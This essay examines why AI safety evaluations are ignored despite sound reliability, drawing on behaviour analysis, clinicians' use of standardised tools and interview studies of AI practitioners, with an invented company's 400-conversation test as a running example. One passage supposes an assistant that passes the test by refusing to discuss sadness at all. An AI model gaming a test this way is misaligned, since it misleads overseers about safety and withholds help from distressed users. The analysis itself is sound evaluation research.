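# Social validity and use of AI safety evaluations: why sound tests are ignored and how to measure whether teams accept and act on them

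## What social validity means for a safety evaluation

A procedure has social validity when the people concerned judge that its goals matter, its methods are acceptable and its results are worth having. The term comes from applied behaviour analysis, a branch of psychology that changes people's behaviour by changing their surroundings and the consequences of their actions. Researchers have since applied it to medicine, recruitment and social insurance. It is relevant to AI because companies test their systems for dangerous behaviour before release, and a test can measure that behaviour accurately without changing what the company does.

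A safety evaluation is a procedure that tests an AI system for harmful behaviour or dangerous capability and reports a result. Its instrument is the part that can be reused on other systems, such as a dataset with a scoring rule, a questionnaire, or instructions for human raters. A benchmark is a standardized instrument, made of tasks and a metric, for comparing systems. It becomes an audit benchmark when an internal or external auditor uses it to check a system against a stated standard, such as a maximum share of unsafe replies. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, point out that developers, critics, purchasers and policymakers all rely on benchmarks for decisions far removed from research.

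Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. It is harder to achieve with language models because the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. If a model fails 10 of 100 prompts on Monday and 30 of the same 100 on Tuesday, with nothing changed, the score is mostly noise. Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures the concept it is meant to measure. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example. Checking whether a model's statements are true covers part of it, but it also takes studies of human readers to find out whether people believe the false ones, and studies of the channels that carry them to find out how far they spread. A benchmark that scored only truth but was presented as a measure of misinformation risk would have weak construct validity, even if its scores were reliable.

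A hypothetical company has six product teams, each building an assistant on the same underlying model. Its safety staff have a test of 400 scripted conversations that counts how often an assistant gives unsafe advice to a distressed user. When the staff run the test twice on a series of model versions, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.95, so the versions come out in nearly the same order both times. The scoring rule also agrees well with clinicians who label the same replies. This is good evidence of reliability but only decent evidence of construct validity, because the clinicians' agreement about the replies doesn't show that the 400 scripts represent what distressed people actually type. Despite this evidence, no release has ever changed because of the test.

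### Wolf's three questions

Behaviour analysts faced a similar problem with their treatments half a century ago. In the field's founding description, published in 1968, Donald Baer, Montrose Wolf and Todd Risley told researchers to study what people do and to discount what people report about themselves unless someone had checked the report independently. In a 1976 talk, published as *Social validity* (1978), Wolf argued that the field should also ask its clients what they thought. A post on the blog of the Association for Behavior Analysis International (ABAI), *why is survey research in behavior analysis so god awful bad* (2025), quotes Wolf as having prepared for abuse and ridicule from editors and readers, but the idea caught on. By one review's count, almost half the papers in the field's journals now include social validity data.

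Taylor, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Socially Meaningful Case Conceptualization*, reprint Wolf's questions about goals, procedures and effects. Wolf asked, "Are the specific behavioral goals really what society wants?" He also asked whether participants, caregivers and other consumers find the treatment procedures acceptable, and whether consumers are satisfied with all the results, including unpredicted ones.

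A treatment can be measured precisely or delivered correctly and still have goals or procedures that autistic people object to. *The Social Validity of Behavioral Interventions* (Baiden, Williams and colleagues, 2024) asked 235 autistic adults, recruited online, about common goals of behavioural treatment for autistic children. Some 96% endorsed reducing dangerous situations, but fewer than 20% endorsed reducing repetitive, self-stimulating movements or sounds. A therapist could count those movements precisely and succeed in reducing them, even though most of these respondents did not want that for the child. In *Social Validity of Pivotal Response Treatment for Young Autistic Children*, autistic adults objected to parts of the treatment even though the people delivering it had met the standard for following the protocol.

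Ilene Schwartz and Donald Baer later called the failure of social validity "social invalidity". *Social validity as an interactive process* (Agana, Sidener and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument that consumers may stop using a programme, avoid it or campaign against it if they see no point in its goals, dislike its methods or get nothing they value from its outcome.

Wolf offered little guidance on how to collect these judgements. In 1977, between Wolf's talk and its publication, Alan Kazdin called for structured, rigorous measurement. Agana and colleagues describe the two methods he set out. In a social comparison, the researcher compares a client's behaviour with that of a suitable group of other people. In a subjective evaluation, experts or people who know the client give their opinion of the change. The invented company, for example, might compare the assistant's rate of unsafe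 advice with that of trained helpline volunteers, and might ask the volunteers whether a drop in that rate would make a difference to callers. Kazdin warned that the right comparison group may be hard to find and that opinions may correspond poorly with what observers see. His call led to validated rating scales, beginning with his own in 1980, although ABAI complains that most survey work in the field still breaks rules from undergraduate textbooks.

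Researchers have also asked some of Wolf's questions more often than others. *Social Validity Assessment in Social Competence Interventions for Preschool Children* covers 90 studies, of which 24 measured social validity. Of those, nineteen looked at effects, eight at procedures and seven at goals. The small number that looked at goals is a concern, because improving the procedure can't correct a wrong goal.

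For a safety evaluation, the question about goals is whether the people who would have to act think the behaviour is worth preventing in the system they are responsible for. The question about procedures is whether they accept how the test is run, including the scripts, the scoring rule, the labour and who gets to see the score. The question about effects is whether, once they have the results, they think those results were worth having. This last question also covers what Wolf called "unpredicted" results. For example, if an assistant learns to pass the 400 conversations by refusing to discuss sadness at all, the question includes what the team that has to ship it thinks of that outcome.

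Unlike a treatment, which is supposed to help directly, an assessment produces information, and any benefit depends on what somebody does next. *Social validity of work ability evaluations and official decisions* (Karlsson, Sandqvist and colleagues, 2021) studied such an assessment in Sweden, where the social insurance agency can send a person on sick leave to a team of clinicians who test the person's capacity for work. A case manager at the agency then decides about benefits. The researchers interviewed 30 people after the tests and 27 of them again after the decision, so that losing benefits would not affect their opinions of the tests. Most found that the test results described them fairly, though many thought the format too rigid. But interviewees saw the decision as poorly argued and unrelated to the results. The sample is small, and only six of the 35 testing units agreed to take part.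 Still, the study is a closer precedent for AI safety testing than any treatment study, because the problem lay in the link between results that people broadly accepted and the decision those results were meant to inform.

### Neighbouring concepts

Face validity, which is whether a test appears to measure the right thing, is easy to confuse with social validity. Clients tended to accept the Swedish occupational therapists' tasks because they resembled real work, down to the interruptions by e-mail. One client, by contrast, found it absurd that a physician had simply pressed on a sore back. But lifelike tasks did not make clients accept a decision they could not connect with those tasks. Conversely, a test that feeds a model garbled strings looks silly, but a security team whose last release broke on such strings will still want the results.

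The invented company's evaluation seems to have construct validity but not social validity. The reverse also happens. Weidinger and colleagues describe how developers keep using static benchmarks (fixed sets of test items) in release criteria and marketing, even though these benchmarks are poorly suited to showing how a deployed system performs. A popular test may therefore be a bad one, so asking teams what they think of a test cannot replace checking whether it works. Schwartz and Baer likewise held that opinions about treatments complement objective measures.

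A team doesn't have to drop a procedure that works because people dislike it. Agana and colleagues retell an example from the behaviour analyst Robert Hawkins, about a foster-care programme in which young people kept objecting to a system of points and rewards. The staff believed in the system and kept it, but they let those who were doing well leave it, provided they went back on it if their behaviour slipped. Hawkins thought the change may have helped, though nobody formally tested this.

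Medical educators have a formula that puts these properties side by side. *Case-Based Discussion in United Kingdom General Practice Training* gives it as Cees van der Vleuten's utility equation:

Utility = Reliability × Validity × Educational impact × Cost-effectiveness × Acceptability

The five factors have no common scale, so the formula can't really be calculated, but multiplying them means that a zero for any one makes the whole product zero. If they were added, a very reliable test could make up for being unacceptable to everyone. "Educational impact" covers what people learn or do as a result of the test. *Instruments to measure patient experience of healthcare quality in hospitals*, a systematic review that graded hospital questionnaires partly on this property, calls a validated and reliable instrument futile if no action, learning or impact follows.

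Usability is narrower than social validity. It covers only how easily a person can run the test and read the output. A test can run with one command and produce a clear chart about a danger that no one on the team believes is real. People also put up with clumsy tools when they badly want the answer.

Adoption is a team's decision to start using an evaluation, and uptake is the extent to which people run it, read the results and act on them. Neither proves that anyone approves of the evaluation. A manager can order a test that the whole team resents, and the Swedish clients had strong reason to turn up because refusing meant losing their benefits. A team can also think well of a test and never start using it because nobody has time. If all six teams at the invented company switched on the 400-conversation test and no one opened the results, adoption would be complete and uptake close to zero.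 Even the unchanged releases are ambiguous evidence of low uptake, because every version may have passed and needed no changes.

### Acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility

Behaviour analysts often use "acceptability" to mean all of social validity. Implementation researchers, who study how proven practices get into routine use, distinguish acceptability from appropriateness and feasibility. In *Psychometric assessment of three newly developed implementation outcome measures* (2017), Weiner, Lewis and colleagues start from definitions by Enola Proctor and colleagues and observe that all three are judgements of fit, each against a different criterion.

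Acceptability is whether a user finds the evaluation agreeable or satisfactory. This judgment is personal, so two engineers with the same job can read the same 400 scripts and disagree about whether they are fair or contrived.

Appropriateness is whether users find that the evaluation fits the system, setting or problem at hand. Their objections may be technical, as when a team building a spreadsheet helper doubts that distressed users ever reach it. They may also be social, as when a team thinks only clinicians should grade replies about mental health. Such doubts can be well founded. Weidinger and colleagues report that by December 2023 fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the broader context of use.

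Feasibility is whether people can carry out the evaluation with the time, money, skill and access available. For example, Weidinger and colleagues cite figures for HELM, a suite of benchmarks from Stanford University. A single run on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of processor time for the open ones, even though two companies let the testers use their models for free.

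Weiner and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements often move together. A clinician whose employer imposes a practice may find it unacceptable because it reduces her autonomy, and also inappropriate because it conflicts with the clinic's philosophy of treatment. Distinguishing the judgements is still useful because the remedies differ. Money will help a team that likes a test but can't afford it, but it won't help the spreadsheet team. Weiner and colleagues expect all three judgements to correlate with adoption, but did not test this hypothesis in their study.

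Acceptability, appropriateness and feasibility match Wolf's questions only loosely. Acceptability mostly concerns procedures. Appropriateness covers much of the question about goals, since a team can agree that unsafe advice is terrible but deny that its own product gives it. Feasibility adds a practical constraint that Wolf's wording leaves out. None of the three quite captures Wolf's question about whether the results were worth having. Researchers tend to use these three as early indicators in pilot studies, before there are many results to judge.

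### The people who would have to act

For Wolf, the judges of a programme's social validity are its consumers, whom Schwartz and Baer later sorted into four kinds, from the person receiving the service to the wider community. In 1993 the psychologist Heinz Schuler used the term differently, in work on hiring, to mean how fair candidates consider a selection process. *The social validity of a national assessment centre* (Burgess, Roberts and colleagues, 2014) lists the four features that Schuler thought candidates should get: relevant information about the job, a chance to show what they can do, transparency about the process and feedback on the result. The study applied this scheme to doctors seeking places in Australian general practice training. Of 1,930 candidates, 886 wrote comments. About 43% of those who commented valued the chance to show their skills in face-to-face interviews, and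 the same share complained about the written test, mainly that it allowed too little time or was hard to interpret.

Wolf's sense matters most for a safety evaluation because an AI system takes the test, and the people whose acceptance is in question are those who receive the score. Schuler's concerns still apply, because a product team whose assistant fails may well feel that it has failed an exam itself, and may react as a rejected candidate would.

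An acting team is a group that is expected to act on a result. The invented company has three kinds, and the same score is useful to each in a different way. The training engineers can change the underlying model, for instance by adding examples of good replies to people in distress to its training data. All six assistants run on that model, so a fix to it reaches all of them. But a count of unsafe replies alone doesn't help the engineers much. They need the failed conversations, grouped by what went wrong, before the next round of training begins.

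A product team can't retrain the model, but it can rewrite its assistant's standing instructions, filter the replies, or have the assistant pass certain conversations to a human or a helpline. To make these changes, the team needs the result for its own assistant with its own instructions in place, rather than an average over all six assistants, which would be nearly useless to it.

The release committee can delay a launch, approve it on conditions or let it through. A committee member who hears that the test has a reliability of 0.95 learns that it ranks model versions consistently, but not how many unsafe replies in 400 are too many. A result has actionability if its user can tell from it what to do next. Without an agreed limit on unsafe replies, the test result lacks actionability for the committee, though it may have it for the engineers.

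## Why clinicians leave well-tested instruments unused

Mental health care is the best-studied case of professionals leaving sound instruments unused. Clinicians can diagnose depression or anxiety from an impression formed in conversation, or they can use a standardized assessment, in which every patient answers the same questions and the answers are scored by fixed rules. Researchers have tested many of these assessments for reliability and validity, and for more than twenty years they have asked clinicians why they use these tools so little.

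Standardised diagnostic tools often pick up problems that ordinary assessment misses. *The acceptability and effectiveness of standardised diagnostic assessment approaches* (Basheer, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten studies of services for children and adolescents. In one of them, 32.7% of children at Norwegian clinics met the criteria for an anxiety disorder on a structured interview called the KSADS, while the national patient register recorded such disorders in only 5%. Some of the additional diagnoses may be wrong, but half of the children who met the criteria had come to the clinic for something other than anxiety, so an unstructured conversation could have missed it.

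### How much clinicians use the tools

In *Assessment Practices of Child Clinicians* (2017), Jonathan Cook and colleagues grouped 1,510 American clinicians by their overall pattern of assessment. They found that 76.7% primarily used unstandardized methods, 11.9% regularly used both standardized and unstandardized methods, and the rest fell into two small groups of minimal and selective assessors. Basheer and colleagues overstate the problem when they report that the 76.7% did not use standardized tools, since clinicians in that group may still occasionally hand out a symptom checklist.

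Cho and Hawley (2026), in *Latent Profile Analysis of Distinct Patterns of Treatment and Assessment Practices*, reported a similar figure, with 83% of 1,092 American clinicians belonging to groups that rarely used standardized measures. This supports the earlier figure less strongly than an independent study would, because Kristin Hawley worked on both analyses, which appear to use the same postal survey.

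Clinicians avoid the tools even though they think validity is important. *Clinicians' attitudes toward standardized assessment and diagnosis within child and adolescent psychiatry* (Danielson, Månsdotter and colleagues, 2019) reports a questionnaire answered by 345 of the 411 staff who received it in Stockholm's public child psychiatry service. About 85% agreed that clinicians should use assessments with demonstrated reliability and validity. But only 16% agreed that standardized measures provide more useful information than informal interviews or observations, and only 8% thought the tools were readily available in the languages their patients' families speak. Danielson and colleagues conclude that staff thought the tools told them nothing they couldn't learn by talking to families, but more than two thirds of the staff rejected a statement to that effect. Many seem to have held the reasonable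 view that a tool adds something to an interview without being better than one. The researchers also asked how much staff used the tools, but the answers were too varied to group reliably.

Navandi, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, compared attitudes with reported use and found only a weak connection. They asked 585 clinicians, mostly in Britain, the United States, Sweden and the Netherlands, how they assess depression. About 76% agreed that it is important to use standardized methods with high validity and reliability. This agreement had a correlation of 0.20 with how often clinicians used rating scales and 0.14 with how often they used structured interviews. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so agreement accounts for about 4% of the variation in the use of rating scales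 and 2% for structured interviews.

Of these clinicians, 83% used standardized rating scales with at least some patients. But 80% relied on experience and judgement to combine the information into a conclusion, and only 11% used a statistical method such as a formula or a cut-off score. Navandi and colleagues cite decades of research in which statistical methods did as well as expert judgement or modestly better. They also acknowledge that few validated models combine several scales with a patient's history, so a clinician who wanted to follow the research might have nothing suitable to use. The clinicians were recruited online and described their own habits, so the real use of standardized methods may be lower than these figures suggest.

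Clinicians can also give a test and then ignore the result. Danielson and colleagues cite a 2003 survey by Garland, Kruse and Aarons, whose respondents had to give standardized progress measures to their young patients. The vast majority did so, but 92% had never used the scores in their clinical work.

A British trial in Basheer and colleagues' review tested whether adding a tool changes what services do. The researchers offered an online assessment called the DAWBA, which assigns likely diagnoses, to the families of about half of 1,225 referred children. About 80% of those families completed it. Yet services accepted 57% of referrals with the DAWBA and 55% without it, and they diagnosed emotional disorders in 11% of children with it and 12% without it. These outcomes alone don't show whether clinicians skipped the reports, disagreed with them, or agreed but had no appointments to offer.

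### Is practicality the main obstacle?

The psychologists Amanda Jensen-Doss and Kristin Hawley gave an influential answer in 2010, based on a survey of 1,442 American clinicians who treated children. Their questionnaire, the Attitudes toward Standardized Assessment scales (ASA), has 22 statements that clinicians rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Danielson and colleagues later translated it for use in Stockholm.

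Seven statements concern psychometric quality, meaning whether the tools are reliable and valid and whether the clinician cares about that. Five concern benefit over clinical judgement, meaning whether a tool improves on what a trained clinician can see without it. The other ten concern practicality, such as whether the tools take too long, whether families can read them and whether the clinician has had adequate training.

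Each of the three attitudes predicted use when analyzed separately. Jensen-Doss and Hawley then put all three into a single regression, which estimates how strongly each attitude is associated with use when the other two are held constant. Only practicality still predicted use. Among clinicians who found the tools equally practical, how highly they rated the tools' validity did not help predict who used them more.

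Cho and Hawley found the same pattern when they compared their largest group of clinicians, who rarely used standardized measures, with the 17% who used them more often. With other characteristics held constant, each extra point on the practicality scale cut the odds of being in the low-use group by about 80% (odds ratio 0.19). The odds ratios for benefit over judgement and psychometric quality were 0.83 and 1.10, and neither differed reliably from 1, which would mean no effect.

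Basheer and colleagues, by contrast, report that training, profession and views on psychometric quality, feasibility and benefit over judgement all predicted use. Some of this conflict is only apparent, because they don't separate attitudes that predict use on their own from those that still predict it in a joint model. Jensen-Doss and Hawley also found that each of the three attitudes predicted use on its own. Basheer and colleagues also cite the Stockholm survey for their claim, although it could not test use. Training does matter. Cook and colleagues found that clinicians who relied on unstandardized methods were less likely to report adequate training than those who regularly used both standardized and unstandardized methods. But this is hardly evidence against the importance of practicality, because the ASA treats adequate training as part of it.

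The American results still conflict with a survey of 606 clinicians in Norway's public mental health services, where all three attitudes independently predicted use. One possible reason is that the attitudes overlap. In Cho and Hawley's data the three scales correlate with one another at 0.56 or 0.57, so a clinician who finds the tools impractical tends to think less of their quality too. With this much overlap, fairly small differences between samples can change which attitude independently predicts use. The wording of the scales may add to the overlap. One of the practicality statements is that the information from a tool isn't worth the time it takes, and a clinician could agree either because the tool is slow or because the information is poor.

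Working conditions may also matter. Just over half of Cho and Hawley's clinicians worked solely in their own private practice, where they would have to buy the tools and find time to score them. A public service can provide the tools and the time. If colleagues in a service have similar practical support, practicality can't explain much of the difference in their use of the tools, and beliefs about quality may explain more. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by giving the ASA to staff in services with different levels of support.

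None of these surveys shows that impracticality causes non-use, because they measured attitudes and use at the same time. A clinician who uses a tool often will get faster at it and may therefore come to find it practical. Danielson and colleagues describe a training course in cognitive behavioural therapy that improved clinicians' opinions of the tools, including their feasibility. Use rose during the course but declined somewhat after it ended, so better opinions were not enough to sustain the increase.

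A measure's practicality also depends on how useful it is in treatment, not just on how quick it is. Klein, Luis Sanchez and Barnett (2021), in *Improving the Quality of Children’s Mental Health Care with Progress Measures*, surveyed 324 therapists who deliver Parent–Child Interaction Therapy, in which weekly measurements determine when the therapist teaches the parents new skills and when the family can finish. The therapists preferred a measure based on observing parent and child to a brief form that parents fill in. In interviews, 23 of them mentioned ease of use, but also whether a measure helped to guide the session and whether it was built into the treatment. Because these therapists delivered a treatment organized around measurement, they were probably more favourable to measurement than most. But they still preferred the measures in this therapy, where the score determined what they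 did next, to those in the rest of their practice.

### Pragmatic measurement and the PAPERS scale

In 2013 Russell Glasgow and William Riley responded to this problem with criteria for "pragmatic" measures. Hull, Boulton and colleagues (2022) summarize them in *Defining, conceptualizing and evaluating pragmatic qualities of quantitative instruments measuring implementation determinants*. A pragmatic measure must be important to the people concerned, place little burden on respondents and staff, be actionable and be sensitive to change. Ideally, it should also be broadly applicable, serve as a benchmark, be unlikely to cause harm, have strong psychometric properties and relate to a theory. The criteria therefore recommend psychometric strength, which test developers have usually put first, but don't require it.

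Later writers have blurred this distinction. Hull and colleagues found nine articles that defined or described pragmatic measurement, and "reliable" and "valid" were among the most frequent descriptions, along with "brief" and "not burdensome". They ask whether an instrument can be both practical and psychometrically strong or must sacrifice one for the other, and the literature they reviewed doesn't settle the question. They also warn that people without a practical instrument may write their own or alter an existing one, and that without expertise they are likely to produce something neither valid nor reliable.

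The Psychometric and Pragmatic Evidence Rating Scale (PAPERS) scores an instrument's psychometric and pragmatic qualities separately. *An updated protocol for a systematic review of implementation-related measures* (Lewis, Mettert and colleagues, 2018) describes its development for rating measures used in implementation research. The finished scale has 14 criteria, each scored −1 (poor), 0 (no evidence), 1 (minimal), 2 (adequate), 3 (good) or 4 (excellent). Nine are psychometric, with a maximum total of 36, and five are pragmatic, with a maximum total of 20.

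Two of the psychometric criteria are whether items meant to measure the same thing give similar scores and whether the test has the expected structure. Three more are whether the score correlates with measures of related concepts, can be told apart from measures of distinct ones, and differs between groups that ought to differ. Raters also check whether the score agrees with an established measure taken at the same time, predicts a later outcome, and detects change. The last criterion is norms, meaning published averages and spreads from a large enough sample.

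Lewis and colleagues had questionnaires and similar measures in mind, but PAPERS can also be applied to the invented company's test of 400 conversations. With scores that are also invented, the test gets 3 on the psychometric criterion for agreement with an established measure, because its scoring rule matches clinicians' labels well, and 1 for norms, because the staff have results from only a few model versions. It gets 0 on the other seven psychometric criteria, for a total of 4 out of 36. For instance, nobody at the company has checked whether a high count of unsafe replies predicts complaints after release. The correlation of 0.95 between repeated runs does not add to the score, because PAPERS has no criterion for agreement between repeated measurements.

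*Quantitative measures of health policy implementation determinants and outcomes* lists the five criteria for judging whether an instrument is pragmatic. *What validated instruments, that measure implementation outcomes, are suitable for use* gives one set of limits for rating brevity, from minimal for instruments with more than 100 items to excellent for those with fewer than ten.

| Pragmatic criterion | The invented company's test | Score |
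|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 400 conversations | 1 |
| Simplicity of language | Everyday wording, with a few clinical terms in the scoring rule | 3 |
| Cost | Free to all six teams | 4 |
| Training burden | An engineer needs a day of instruction | 2 |
| Analysis burden | A single count, but no agreed limit to compare it with | 1 |
| Total | | 11 of 20 |

The low score for brevity is misleading here. Long questionnaires tire people but not language models, so the extra length only adds computing time. The low score for analysis is more useful because it reflects the lack of a limit, which the release committee needs in order to act on the result.

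PAPERS also omits much of what Glasgow and Riley required. Lewis and colleagues report that early work with prospective users suggested a pragmatic measure should be acceptable, compatible, easy and useful. The final criteria mostly cover "easy", which is closer to usability than to social validity.

Totals from different reviews may not be comparable either. When several studies report on the same property, Lewis and colleagues planned to use the worst score, whereas *Evaluation of measures of sustainability and sustainability determinants* takes the median. If an instrument scored 4, 3 and 1 for detecting change in three studies, it would get a 1 under the worst-score rule and a 3 under the median.

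### What applies to AI teams

AI teams, like clinicians, probably endorse validated methods more often than they use them, since nothing about this gap is specific to medicine. If the invented company asked its six product teams whether validated safety tests matter, most would probably say yes, but the company would learn little about which teams would run one. It would have to measure use separately.

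Practical obstacles such as training, time and language probably matter to AI teams too. A product team whose users write in Arabic would have much the same complaint as the Stockholm staff if all 400 scripts were in English. Some clinicians also worry that a structured interview will get in the way of building rapport with a patient, but that concern has no obvious counterpart in an automated test.

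The clinical research is less helpful for understanding how organizations decide. A therapist in private practice can choose a tool, read the score and change the treatment alone, but in an AI company different people usually take the equivalent steps. The average attitude towards a test could therefore look favourable even if the one person able to delay a launch thinks the test is worthless.

The consequences of a bad result also differ. A worrying score on a diagnostic tool is information about a patient, whereas a bad score on a safety evaluation is about something the team itself built, and can delay the launch or embarrass the people responsible. The ASA has no statement about being judged by the result, so a company that gave it unchanged to its engineers could miss one of their main reasons for avoiding a test. Progress measures are a closer parallel than diagnostic tools, because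 a patient who fails to improve may reflect badly on the therapist. Therapists interviewed about such measures have expressed fears of being evaluated.

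## Why AI teams pass over published safety evaluations

Most of what researchers know about how AI teams treat safety evaluations comes from interviews. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people in industry handle fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. Of these studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and two used controlled experiments. Companies have adopted more toolkits and guidelines since 2019, but practitioners still lack training and organizational support, and the tools often don't fit their products. Interviews are a good way to find reasons like these, but interviewing a dozen or so people can't show how common a reason is across an industry.

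### Not useful, or useful and not used

*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews from June to August 2024 with 12 people who evaluated systems built on large language models, such as chatbots and search engines. Half worked for large technology companies, and the rest for start-ups, large companies outside technology and a nonprofit. Representational harms occur when a system demeans a social group, portrays it more negatively than others or leaves it out. For example, a story generator might make every thief a member of the same ethnic group.

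Researchers have published many instruments for measuring such harms, and the interviewees knew a range of them. But no more than two of the 12 interviewees used any one instrument, and all 12 described problems that had kept them from using published ones.

Harvey and colleagues sort the problems into two types. An instrument is "not useful" if it doesn't meaningfully measure what the practitioner wants to measure or otherwise fails to meet their needs. It is "not used" if something else gets in the way, such as a licence or a lack of time, which can happen to even a useful instrument. Usefulness depends on the user, so a dataset that suits a team building a public chatbot may not suit a team building a tool for lawyers.

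Before the interviews, the researchers listed seven desirable properties of instruments, based on their own experience and a literature review. Validity and specificity mattered most to the 12 interviewees, who all considered both and rejected instruments that lacked either.

Several interviewees couldn't judge an instrument's validity because its designers had never clearly defined the concept it was meant to measure. Others lost confidence after looking at the data. One examined a dataset that was supposed to measure gender bias in hate speech detectors and found many samples that merely contained words about gender. Another said that every public benchmark they used had a couple of rows that made no sense, which made them doubt the rest. Half of the interviewees were also uneasy about using public datasets because of contamination, which happens when test items appear in a model's training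 data. Developers seldom disclose that data, so an outsider can't tell whether a model behaves well or has memorized the test.

Specificity is whether an instrument fits a particular system, its uses and its setting closely enough. It resembles what implementation researchers call appropriateness. One interviewee's team wrote its own tests because the published ones covered casual chat and its product was for the workplace. Another interviewee doubted that the racial stereotypes in a ready-made dataset would match those that appeared in their system.

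Interviewees usually considered interpretability and actionability only after they had judged an instrument valid and specific enough. Interpretability was a problem because a benchmark gives a score without showing what score should cause concern. On actionability, several people said they put off measuring a harm if they couldn't already see how to reduce it. This is a sensible use of time, but a team that measures only what it knows how to fix won't find out how large its other problems are, and so has less reason to look for ways to fix them.

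Reliability hardly affected anyone's choice. Nobody reported rejecting an instrument for unstable scores, although published research has often found such instability. Harvey and colleagues suggest that instruments failed on validity or specificity before anyone considered reliability. Another reason may be that practitioners can spot a bad row by reading it but have to run a test several times to see instability. Scalability, the ability to cope with a growing workload, mattered mainly to two people who wanted to run measurements on live products, where extra calls to a language model slow the replies. Nobody mentioned choosing an instrument for the seventh property, extensibility, which means that users can adapt the instrument to other systems and settings.

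This order is awkward for the invented company because its best evidence is about reliability. A product team that used the same order as these practitioners would first ask whether the 400 scripts resemble what its own users type, and the safety staff could tell the team little about that.

People may not actually choose in this order. The interviewers asked about the seven properties, which may explain why nobody proposed an eighth. The clinicians in the depression survey also said that validity was important, but their agreement barely predicted what they used. The interviewees may have described how a conscientious professional ought to choose.

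Interviewees also described practical and institutional barriers. One interviewee's employer had promised customers not to disclose their data, which ruled out many external tools, especially closed ones. Another interviewee's team had to use datasets that met the company's licensing rules, so it built its own version of one that didn't. People lacked the time to search for instruments that probably existed, so they made new ones. Four interviewees said they had limited incentives to measure representational harms, especially compared with other kinds of harm.

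One start-up's release process was also a poor match for benchmarks. It followed the software engineering practice of keeping a small set of test cases that a system must pass before release. The company wanted perhaps 30 cases that should never fail, but a benchmark produces a percentage over thousands of items, and the company had no clear way to choose the 30. The invented company would have the same difficulty if its release process had room for only 30 of the 400 conversations.

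Few of the people Harvey and colleagues approached agreed to talk, and those who did had probably had more trouble with published instruments than most. All the interviews were in English, with people in North America and Europe. The interviewees said they had the same difficulties with other abstract or contested concepts, such as disinformation, but not with things anyone can observe directly, such as whether a system outputs phone numbers. Unsafe advice to a distressed person is also a contested concept.

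### Why a good score settles so little

For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. Some interviewees worked on safety, but the questions were about benchmarks in general, so much of the evidence concerns tests of knowledge and skill.

To explain the answers, Hardy and colleagues used the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues published in 2003. It combines several earlier models of why people take up new information technology and has four conditions.

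| Condition | What the user believes | Hardy and colleagues' verdict on public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | The technology will do the job it is meant for | Not met in product and policy work |
| Effort expectancy | It will be easy to use | Generally met |
| Social influence | People who matter think I should use it | Met |
| Facilitating conditions | My organization and its technical systems support its use | Generally met |

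Performance expectancy failed because product and policy workers couldn't tell from benchmark scores whether a model was good enough. All 19 interviewees used benchmarks to compare models. That is often enough for a researcher, because a better score than last year's method counts as progress, and one interviewee said that a paper that doesn't beat the benchmark won't get published. Someone who has to release a product also needs to know what score is high enough. An engineer gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. Those scores might be impressive if human lawyers scored 60%, but they might be unacceptable if the work required 99%.

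Low scores had more influence than high ones. When a score dropped, engineers looked for a mistake, undid a change or tried to substitute a better version before release. One interviewee called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A high score did not clear a model for release, and one interviewee who built safety benchmarks got nervous when colleagues treated it as if it did. However, a software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

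For safety tests, this asymmetry is reasonable. If the invented company's assistant gives unsafe advice in 10 of the 400 conversations, the team knows for certain that it can happen, but the team knows much less if the assistant passes all 400. Even if the scripts were a random sample of real conversations with distressed users, zero failures in 400 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 0.75%, or 7,500 unsafe conversations per million. Because the scripts were made up, the test can't establish even that upper limit.

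The conclusion that only performance expectancy failed is less secure. Hardy and colleagues fitted the interviews to the theory rather than measuring the four conditions with a questionnaire. Before the interviews, they expected social influence to be present because publications and marketing cite benchmark scores so often. Their sample was also mostly male and included few people who had decided against using benchmarks.

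Their verdict on ease and support also conflicts with what Harvey and colleagues heard about barriers of data security, licensing and time. The choice of benchmarks may explain part of the difference. Several of Hardy's interviewees talked about MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects that most developers already know how to run. Safety benchmarks can be harder to run. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examined 31 of them and found that only 39% of the code repositories ran without modification.

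The American clinicians seemed to show the opposite, because practicality was the only attitude that independently predicted whether they used a standardized tool. The two findings can both be right. If nearly everyone finds a famous benchmark easy to run, ease can't explain why only some people rely on it, and doubts about its value will explain more. The findings may also differ because one comes from interviews and the other from a regression. People can explain why they distrust a test more easily than they can recognize that they would have used it if it took ten minutes.

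### Developers who hear nothing back

People who write safety benchmarks often don't know whether or how they are used. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026. Four worked in industry and one in academia, and they had built evaluations on subjects including mental health, bias and toxicity. They thought safety benchmarks should guide progress and allow comparisons between models, and one hoped they could hold companies to account. But they didn't know whether anyone used their own benchmarks for these purposes, or at all. One had put a benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether any model developer had adopted it.

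The developers didn't use published benchmarks in their own safety work either. Those in industry relied on red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into bad behaviour, and on user logs and feedback. One developer said that companies often publicize safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. Another, who had often found published benchmarks lacking, feared that they gave model developers a false sense of safety.

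This is worrying because few people know the weaknesses of these benchmarks better than those who build them. But their choice also reflects their access to user logs, which academics and regulators usually can't read. A benchmark that a company's employees don't need may still be the best evidence available to outsiders.

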